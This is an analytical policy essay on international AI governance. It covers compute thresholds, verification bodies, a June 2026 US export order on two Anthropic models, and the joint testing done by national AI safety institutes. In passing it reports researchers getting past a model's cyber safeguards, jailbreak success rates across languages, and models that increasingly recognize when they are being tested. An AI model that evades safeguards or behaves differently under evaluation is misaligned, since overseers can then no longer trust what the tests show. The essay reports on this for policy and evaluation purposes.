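Even perfect checks would show only that a developer had followed the rules. Baker and colleagues stress that choosing technical rules that reduce the danger is a separate and unsolved problem. Existing rules also don't yet come with reliable checks. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they used, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

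### How a fixed limit wears out

A fixed limit on training compute can become too high or too low over time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year. The table applies both rates to a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

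| Years after adoption | Limit that covers the same capability | Limit that keeps pace with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

Three years after a limit is set, a training run at that limit would produce a system that would originally have taken 27 times as much computing. A regulator would therefore have to divide the limit by 27 to keep supervising the same capability, or multiply it by 64 to supervise only the leading developers. These two limits differ by a factor of 1,728, and no measurement can settle which is right, because the choice depends on what the limit is for. Belfield wants such thresholds to rise so that they affect only a small number of systems, whereas a halt on dangerous capabilities would need them to fall.

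Whether efficiency triples or only doubles each year, a fixed limit on computing would loosen tenfold in a short time for a treaty. If efficiency triples each year, after 2.1 years the limit would allow capability that originally needed ten times as much computing. If it doubles, this would take 3.3 years.

Vermeer argues that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous system would take fewer resources to build and rely less on assets that governments can monitor.

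### Who may change the number

In the EU, the European Commission may change the threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member governments. The Act has no formula for changing the threshold automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. In the United States, President Biden set a reporting threshold by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. Both procedures are faster than a treaty, but neither binds other governments.

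Changing a treaty normally requires its parties to agree and, in many countries, the legislature to approve. New START let a joint commission adjust technical details but not the parties' basic obligations, and a stricter compute limit would surely count as a basic obligation. The chemical weapons convention is more flexible, since members can update its lists of chemicals without ratifying a new agreement. Even so, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members didn't add the Novichok agents to the list until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Over the 27 months between the attack and the change taking effect, a threefold annual gain in training efficiency would compound to a factor of about 12.

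Two governments that trusted each other enough could revise a limit directly, but a hundred would need to delegate the decision to a smaller group or agree on a formula in advance. A formula could, for instance, cut the limit by two-thirds every year, but if the rate of progress changed, someone would need the authority to correct the formula. Revising the limit is therefore the step that comes closest to requiring a central body. A small expert committee with no inspectors would be enough, provided the treaty states what the limit is for.

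### The case for one verifier

The most familiar arguments for a central verifier are that it would be neutral and would apply a common standard of evidence. When the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, other governments had to choose between the claims of two interested parties. A respected inspectorate would not have ended the dispute, but it would have given everyone else a neutral assessment. It could also publish in advance how much evidence it needs, which would make it harder for a government to demand stronger proof against a friend than against an enemy.

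Most states also have no other way to get firsthand evidence. They lack spy satellites, and the United States and China are unlikely to open their data centers to dozens of foreign inspectorates, though both might conceivably accept a single inspectorate. This is probably the best argument for a central verifier, because the two governments that could manage without one are also the two whose developers create most of the risk. Public research such as Epoch AI's catalog helps smaller states a little, but it can't show what is running inside a data center.

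A central verifier could protect secrets better than separate ones in some respects, because fewer foreign officials would see inside each data center, but worse in others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that chips could check compliance on site and produce automatic logs, and the multilateral body would audit disputed results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that developers build AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less to see.

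But an organization that holds information about every leading developer would be an exceptional target for spies, and its own members might misuse it. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Security Council replaced the inspection commission that year. An AI verifier would have trouble recovering from a similar scandal, because the companies it inspects would suspect it of passing their methods to competitors.

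Security Council vetoes are a weaker argument against central inspection than they look, because they have mostly blocked penalties, which national governments can impose anyway. The IAEA's board and the OPCW's members have both reached findings that a permanent member of the Council opposed. A central verifier would be more vulnerable if one state could stop its inspections, cut its budget or keep its reports secret, so the members should settle the rules on inspections, funding and publication before debating sanctions.

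A single verifier would also be a single point of failure. If a government expelled the verifier's inspectors, only the few other members with their own intelligence services could still monitor that country. States can reduce this risk by letting national agencies keep monitoring, as the United States and Russia did from space after New START inspections stopped.

The danger grows if the verifier can also shut systems down. Ansari warns that a remote off switch for chips would give whoever controls it a geopolitical advantage that many states would find unacceptable. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through such technology. That requirement seems right, though leaving the off switches with governments would be simpler.

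### The US order of June 2026

Governments already have strong powers of their own. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new organizations, lists national rules with effects abroad as an alternative to creating such organizations. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly such a rule can work.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to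 restrict access to an AI model. The department probably used a type of letter that imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation, as it had earlier for advanced chips.

The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review also questioned whether export law fits.

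On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), and four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organizations. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

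One government thus judged a case and imposed a penalty faster than an international board could call a meeting, but it did so without a published limit or a neutral assessment of the evidence. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to send written findings to Congress within 48 hours and having emergency orders lapse after thirty days unless officials produce new evidence. Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and rests on technical facts. These remedies would improve how the government defines the limit and judges a breach, and the United States could adopt all of them alone.

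The US government has since set up a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, describes it as licensing in practice. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still had not published the framework, and that outsiders could not tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

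Other states gained little security from the June order, and some lost access to tools they wanted for defense. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that offer within days. Allied cyber defenders and foreign AI safety institutes could not use the models either, so fewer people outside the United States could check whether the alarm was justified. Some in the industry worried that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI that Washington could switch off (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Those customers might turn to Chinese models, which a US order can't restrict.

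Export controls also restrict who may use a model, but they do not stop a company from developing a more dangerous one. Chatham House makes this point about US restrictions imposed just before a release, and it applies even more to internal systems like the agent in the Medicare breach. Australia could ban an American model at home, but it could not order the US government to inspect the developer and had no right to see the evidence that Washington used in June.

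## Could the work be divided among several specialized bodies?

A central body would help with some steps much more than with others, so states could give each job to a different organization. One might assess the science, another test models, a third share the benefits of AI and a fourth handle security. Today's bodies mostly developed separately, but these would follow a shared plan for which ones depend on which others. Several groups have drawn up such plans since 2023, and they divide the work differently.

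### Four ways to cut up the field

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups eight functions into four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on AI safety. Several of the authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which the Governance Organization would oversee. Ho and colleagues don't claim that their grouping is the best, and they think the Commission and the Safety Project could easily merge.

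In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. They treat agreeing on norms, coordinating regulation and enforcing rules as three separate jobs, whereas Ho and colleagues would give the first two, and perhaps part of the third, to a single organization. Maas and Villalobos also give emergency response its own model, though they found few proposals for it.

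*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the advisory body that the UN Secretary-General created in 2023, ranks seven governance functions from soft to hard. The softest is scanning for new developments and building scientific consensus, and the hardest is making and enforcing norms. The report's seven recommendations stay near the soft end. The advisory body thought that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with such powers.

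*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists only four functions, but several institutions would share each one. For example, the UN could set minimum standards for everyone while a smaller group of democracies adopted stricter ones.

| Job | Ho and colleagues | *International AI Institutions* | United Nations | Carnegie Endowment | What exists at the end of 2026 |
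|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus | Scientific panel | Scientific understanding | UN panel, *International AI Safety Report* |
| Agree on norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus; policy coordination | Policy dialogue, standards exchange | Standards and regulation | UN dialogue, OECD, standards organizations |
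| Monitor and enforce | The same organization, perhaps | Enforcement | A possible later agency | Standards; collective security | National and EU regulators, export controls |
| Respond to emergencies | No separate function | Emergency response | Voluntary sharing of incidents | Collective security | OECD incident database, a narrow US-China deal |
| Do joint research | AI Safety Project | Joint research | No separate body | Part of sharing benefits | Mostly national institutes |
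| Share access and benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits | Training network, fund, data framework | Access and benefits | Scattered aid programs |

Governments have mostly built the parts that require the least of them. Of the four bodies Ho and colleagues proposed, only the Commission has a close counterpart. The UN's panel and dialogue both come from the advisory body's list, and since 2025 an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in the UN Secretariat has done part of the work that the advisory body proposed for an AI office. Some institution is working on each of Carnegie's four functions, but collective security still depends mainly on national governments. The entries in the enforcement row would be much the same without any of these plans.

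### Why separate the jobs?

Scientists who assess a risk need some distance from the governments that negotiate over it. A government has a reason to soften a finding that it expects to lead to limits on its companies, so Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between experts and policymakers. The IPCC, which assesses climate science, shows that this separation can be limited. Governments review its key summaries line by line, although every change has to agree with the scientists' underlying report. A separate science body could also work at its own pace. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of assessments, which the Carnegie Endowment considers far too slow for AI. Carnegie suggests splitting the science among several panels, like the three that serve the Montreal Protocol.

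Testing requires staff who can find hidden capabilities and companies willing to give them access to their models. This access is risky for companies because, as Ho and colleagues point out, testers could copy a model's weights or use its answers to build an imitation. Testers can do a good deal with the same kind of access that customers have. To study how a model works inside, they need the weights, although those of an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. A company might trust a few dozen vetted specialists with its weights, but is unlikely to trust delegates from 193 governments with them.

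A body that shares the benefits of AI needs a wide membership, because the countries that most need help are largely left out of today's leading AI initiatives. The United Nations estimated that a fund for these countries would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. Security work requires a smaller group, since members have to share secrets and act quickly. Ho and colleagues expect that smaller groups of leading AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first.

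These reasons support separating the jobs more strongly than they support creating separate organizations. One organization could have an open assembly, a small security committee and an independent science panel, much as the IAEA has a conference of all its members and a smaller board. But the parts would still share a director, a budget and a reputation, so a quarrel over inspections could cut off money for training programs.

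### What the split costs

Each hand-off between bodies can fail. If a finding has to pass through five hand-offs and each works 90% of the time, it gets through only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single organization also has hand-offs between departments, but its director can order a department to act. A split system can make its hand-offs more reliable by adding routes. If two independent routes connect each pair of bodies, and each route fails 10% of the time, the finding gets through 95% of the time (0.99⁵). This is a reason to let the bodies' functions overlap a little rather than assign each function to exactly one body.

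Dividing the work can also leave some jobs unassigned. Ho and colleagues' eight functions don't include emergency response, so their four bodies could all work well with none responsible for raising an alarm. Existing UN instruments also leave gaps that no UN agency has a mandate broad enough to cover. The advisory body's report lists 27 instruments from the UN and related organizations that may apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, but governments wrote them for subjects such as labor, trade and human rights. The report lists another 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, none of which is binding.

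Negotiators also lose the chance to trade one issue for another. Suppose a limit on dangerous models would benefit the leading AI states by 3 points and harm everyone else by 2, while a program to share AI would benefit everyone else by 3 and harm the leading states by 2. If separate bodies vote on the two proposals by consensus, both fail, because each leaves one side worse off. A single body could adopt them together, and each side would gain 1 point. The nuclear regime rests on a bargain like this, in which countries get help with nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they won't build weapons.

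Two bodies can still offer access to AI in exchange for safety compliance if the one that shares AI admits only countries that meet the other's safety rules. Ho and colleagues suggest using access to their Collaborative in this way. But countries must find the access worth the conditions, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that strict Western conditions could push them toward China as an alternative supplier. A single body without China would face the same problem, so the problem is partly one of membership, which dividing the work differently would not solve.

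### A dangerous capability in forty countries

An example shows where these drawbacks would appear. Suppose Japan's AI safety institute finds that a US company's model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The company sells the model in forty countries, including the United States, Japan and all 27 members of the European Union. If the company accepts the finding, it may fix the model everywhere within days. The case is harder if the company disputes the finding, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. Under the laws and institutions of late 2026, the disputed finding would then go through five steps.

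1. Assessment: The Japanese institute asks institutes abroad to repeat the test and asks the company for deeper access. The European Commission can demand access to powerful general-purpose models on the EU market. Most other governments can't, and no institute has a duty to check another's finding. The UN panel could write about the new risk, but it doesn't test models.
2. Warning: No treaty clearly obliges Japan to tell the other 39 governments. The UN advisory body proposed only that states share incidents voluntarily, and only significant ones that strained or overwhelmed their agencies. A laboratory result that has harmed nobody would not qualify. California's reporting law applies to developers, so it asks nothing of a foreign institute.
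3. Decision on limits: The European Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model, which would cover 27 countries at once. The US government could use export controls, as it did in June. Japan and the eleven others would each decide alone, and some of them may have no law that reaches a foreign model. No body has the power to set one limit for all forty.
4. Verification: The company adds a filter and announces that it has solved the problem. Any institute can test the filter as an ordinary customer, but none has a duty to do so for countries that lack an institute, or to tell them if the filter fails. The company might also sell a different version abroad.
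5. Penalty: The EU can fine the company, and the United States can block its exports. If a small country bans the model, the company loses very little. No body can penalize the company on behalf of all forty countries, and the United States could veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to make its members do so.

The gaps matter most for the eleven countries outside the EU, Japan and the United States. The other 29 have either an institute or a powerful regulator of their own. The eleven might hear nothing at the second step, and even if they did, they might be unable to act at the third. They would benefit only by luck if the company decided to fix the model worldwide to satisfy EU or US authorities.

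Sending every government the full details is also risky, because a detailed warning could teach someone how to misuse the model. If each of 39 governments independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance that at least one does is about 55% (1 − 0.98³⁹). If only five governments receive them, it is about 10%. All forty therefore need a short alert that names the model and the kind of danger, but only the few that can test or repair the model need details of how it can be misused.

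### The same finding inside one agency

If all forty countries instead belonged to a single agency that did all five jobs, somewhat like Belfield's proposed agency but with more authority, Japan would have to report the finding, the agency's own testers would have to check it, and the agency would have to warn every member and test the company's filter. These duties would fill the gaps at the first, second and fourth steps. There would still be delay, and the World Health Organization (WHO) gives some idea of how much.

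Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's head can then declare one after hearing from a committee of experts. *International AI Institutions* names this procedure as a promising and neglected model for AI, but it can be slow. The WHO knew of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August. In January 2020, its committee was divided over the new coronavirus when it first met, and the declaration came a week later. An AI agency would face similar hesitation, particularly if it also had to promote AI, as Belfield's would.

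The agency's testers might be busy with other models when Japan's report arrived, and they would want to repeat the work before accusing a large company. Its board would have to meet and agree on a limit. If the decision required consensus, the US government could delay it to protect its company, whereas today the European Commission can act for its 27 countries without asking Washington. Testing the filter from outside would be quick, but inspectors would need the US government's cooperation to visit the company. Even after the merger, the agency would have to hand one step, the penalty, to the forty governments, because they control the courts and markets. Governments have the most reason to hold back at that step.

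If the agency's testers wrongly cleared the model, the agency's rules might also bar the Japanese institute from saying so publicly, unless states had agreed to let national institutes publish their disagreements.

On this comparison, merging the bodies does more to supply the missing duties than the missing powers. States could also add those duties to a split system and avoid the merged body's slower board.

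### What a light center would need to do

To address poor coordination, the advisory body proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would act as "glue" between separate institutions. A shared office would cost less than a separate staff for each institution. Its suggested first tasks included comparing the risk thresholds that different jurisdictions use and helping to run a steering committee that would review progress every three months. Quarterly reviews would suit planning, but warnings can't wait that long. The office would also have no authority to require governments or companies to give it information.

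*International AI Institutions* describes a slightly stronger idea, in which a coordinator of international AI law would link existing efforts and start negotiations on neglected issues. Someone would then at least be responsible for finding tasks that nobody is doing. A center would need three more things for the forty-country case to go better.

First, specialized bodies would need shared definitions. The United Nations counted 117 published AI standards by June 2024, yet the organizations that wrote them had no agreed meaning for basic terms such as "safety" and "transparency". A central body would only need to settle which findings count as dangerous, for example that a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and how strong the evidence must be before an institute reports such a finding.

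Reports would also need a common format, ideally a single page giving the model's exact version, the kind of danger, how the institute found it, whether anyone has repeated the test, and who already knows. The center could keep these reports in a restricted register. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, has a clearinghouse where countries share information about these organisms, and the Carnegie Endowment proposes something similar for advances in civilian AI. A register of dangerous capabilities would need much tighter access than such a clearinghouse.

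The duty to pass on warnings matters most. Governments would have to report a confirmed finding within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours as in health. The center would then have to alert every country where the model is on sale, even if the developer's home government objected. Each country would need a contact point that someone monitors, unlike the inbox in the Medicare case. The center should also record which body has agreed to take the next step, and ask again if none has.

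False alarms could hurt a company badly, and after a few of them governments would learn to ignore the center. One proposal in *International AI Institutions* borrows from Interpol, whose "red notices" alert police forces to wanted people. An AI secretariat would issue similar alerts about dangerous systems, and developers could challenge them before an arbitration board. For this to work in an emergency, the alert would have to go out before developers could challenge it.

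A binding duty to warn would require a treaty, but the treaty could be short. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, states adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it entered into force in October. They moved that fast because the accident had just shown the danger of staying silent, and because the convention only required them to share information. Governments that wanted a similar treaty for AI before a disaster would probably need longer.

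None of this would give the center power over the company. With a duty to warn, the eleven exposed countries would learn of the danger within a day or two of its confirmation. To get the model off their markets, they would still need their own laws, or a decision in Brussels or Washington that the company chose to apply everywhere.

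## Have the scientific and testing bodies created since 2023 complemented one another?

Governments have already given two of these jobs to specialized bodies. Two groups of scientists write international assessments of the science of AI, and institutes from ten members test models together. Cihon and colleagues proposed three questions, about conflict, coordination and gaps, that help to judge how well these bodies fit together. The two assessments mostly complement each other, with some duplication. The institutes coordinate well on methods, but governments have learned little about the most dangerous models from their joint tests.

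### Two assessments with one chair

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the UN scientific panel in a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany advise the report and sit on the panel. The report's expert advisers also include a UN nominee.

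Governments influence the report and the UN panel in different ways. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the report, but they only comment on drafts. The writing team had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UN panel's members write their own text. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the General Assembly chose them from more than 2,600 candidates to serve for three years in a personal capacity.

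| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Latest assessment | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI in seven areas |
| Who settles the text | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| US government | Nominated no adviser in 2026 | Voted against the panel |
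| Chinese government | Nominated an adviser | Voted for the panel |

The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The US government had supported the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but not the second. Two scientists from the United States still sit on the panel despite their government's opposition.

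Sources differ on when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met. The Spanish prime minister's office described a gathering in Madrid on 22 April 2026 as the panel's first meeting (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence*, 2026). The panel's website calls it the first in-person meeting. The website's wording is probably more accurate, because the members had been in office since February and could have met online before the Madrid meeting. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the panel held weekly meetings, but did not say when they began.

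### Useful overlap or duplication?

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered, and concentrated on risks from frontier AI. The panel's report covers most of the dropped subjects and adds others, such as farming, schools and AI's poor performance in most of the world's languages. In Tigrinya, for example, a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

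Both reports still discuss cyberattacks, biological misuse, loss of control and jobs. Some of this repetition is useful because the field changes so fast that two assessments published five months apart can keep governments better informed than two published together. The February report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report later and could include it. On one test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the panel reported a success rate of 83.1% for the newest models, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

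The reports reach similar conclusions. Both warn that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and that methods for managing risk are falling behind. Both also describe the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma.

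A second assessment adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a careful assessment endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%, but if the second assessment only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. The evidence from the UN panel's agreement falls somewhere between these two cases, because the panel also cites more than 380 other sources.

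The two methods of writing have different strengths. Forty people have to agree on the panel's text, which favors moderate wording. Bengio's writing team needs no such agreement, so it can describe a disputed risk more sharply. Ressa told the General Assembly that governments should read the panel's report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She also said that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that members agreed across them remarkably easily. A warning that scientists from Russia, China, Iran and the United States all accept is harder for a government to dismiss as one side's view.

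The bodies compete a little for status. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its report the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI, although the *International AI Safety Report* had already appeared twice. In the foreword to the second edition of the *Safety Report*, Bengio called it the most rigorous assessment available. This competition is mild compared with how states have used rival treaties on plant genes, and the two groups still share people and evidence.

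The larger weakness is that coordination depends so much on Bengio. If he misjudged a risk, both reports could repeat the mistake, and if he left, nobody would have a formal duty to keep their scopes aligned. The division of subjects also leaves a gap on military AI. The General Assembly barred the panel from studying it, and the *International AI Safety Report* has no chapter on it.

### A network that dropped the word "safety"

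National institutes can test models themselves, which neither group of scientists does. The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on 20 November 2024 and became its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The same ten were still members in 2026.

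The two most prominent institutes soon changed direction. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on bias. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still studies threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the Trump administration told it to work closely with industry and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The network had no settled chair from February until July, according to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute.

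According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the network changed its name and mandate that December. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it in 2026. The focus on measurement may have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said the center would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

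China is not a member of the network, but a group of Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. There are also informal contacts. Two weeks after the network's launch, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, held a closed workshop on testing with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which more than 20 specialists attended.

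No body created since 2023 to assess the science or test models now has the clear support of both the United States and China. China's government supports both scientific assessments but is outside the testing network, while the US government belongs to the network but backed neither assessment in 2026.

### Three joint tests

The network has published at least three joint tests. Members mainly wanted to learn whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results, so the scores are more useful for judging the testing than the models.

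| | Basic skills | Harmful requests | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Lead institutes | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore and Britain |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Requests in ten languages involving crime, privacy, copying and attempts to defeat safeguards | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking exercises |
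| Main result | Scores depended heavily on test settings | 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable | Best safety rates in any language were about 57% and 35% |
| Largest disagreement | 9.4 points between institutes | 18.9% between an AI judge and people | 28% on average between an AI judge and people |

In the test of basic skills, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore first reported that the model solved 89.9% of them, while the United States reported 96.4%. The institutes then compared their code. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their software read the model's answers differently and that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which cut the error rate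 it had measured by more than half.

The reading test scores differed because testers used different methods, not because anyone made a mistake. The US institute let the model reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain, where the testers gave only basic instructions. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. Governments that want to share a safety threshold therefore have to agree on both the passing score and how hard testers should try to get a model's best performance.

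The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Safeguards were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaks. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

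The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers and compared its grades with those of human reviewers. The grades differed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese. In most of these cases, the answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI judge graded it as acceptable because of the warning. Testers who rely on AI judges to save time could easily miss such answers.

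Human reviewers can also disagree for good legal reasons. Canada's institute reviewed the answers in Cantonese and found that some test prompts made no sense under Canadian law. One treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but its copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A test of whether a model helps make a virus is much easier for institutes to share than a test of whether it helps break the law.

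In the test of AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, with about 1,500 tasks, and Britain led the work on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports much lower safety rates than in the earlier test, where the best result was about 99%, but the results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differed. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use its tools well enough to finish certain tasks. A safety rate of 57% therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved dangerously 43% of the time.

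The hacking exercises had a more worrying flaw. The two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so UK AISI thinks the results may have underestimated what the models could do. Underestimating a dangerous skill is worse than overestimating it, since it could lead a government to think a model is safer than it is.

### Do the findings travel?

The network's members have clearly learned from one another. After the trouble with a single AI judge, the testers used two in the exercise on agents. By the end of 2025 the members had agreed on eight principles, for example that testers should set clear objectives, explain their methods and report how uncertain their results are. They also listed five open questions, including how much testers should reveal about dangerous capabilities (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*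 gives both lists). In 2026 they completed their first guidance document for independent testers. It builds on guidance from NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), so one national agency's work has influenced what all ten members recommend.

The institutes' findings have also changed products. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US and British institutes had found weaknesses in its systems, including ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed problems they reported. This is good evidence that one country's institute can make a product safer elsewhere, because OpenAI sells the same product in many countries. But OpenAI decided what to fix, and the institutes worked with it directly rather than through the network.

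It is harder to show that a finding has changed a decision about a release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They don't say whether any government institute's result was decisive. The network's joint tests were poorly suited to changing release decisions, because the three models it named were already available for anyone to download.

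The network offers little warning of incidents. Australia's institute is a member but received no early warning of the Medicare breach through it. The UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach within months, which helped governments understand the incident but came too late to help anyone respond.

### Unreleased models and missing incident data

Some institutes have access to models that the public can't download. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the US and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024. Other members have no right to the same access, and an agreement between one institute and one company can end at any time. The clearest conflict among the network's members came from outside the network, when the US export order of June 2026 stopped the other members' institutes from testing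 two of the newest models.

The scientists depend on companies for information too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the tests. The panel's account of Mythos Preview relies partly on material from Anthropic. If institutes agree on how to search a model's inner workings for signs of dishonesty, the agreement helps little unless some of them are allowed to look inside the model.

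Incident data is just as patchy. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain a public database of AI incidents, and the European Union will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The panel notes that no common standard exists for analyzing how people use AI without invading their privacy. Neither the panel nor the network can require companies to provide such information. Better reporting by developers would still leave out much of what happens with downloadable models, because developers can't see how people use them.

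## Have the political and rule-making bodies created since 2023 complemented or undercut one another?

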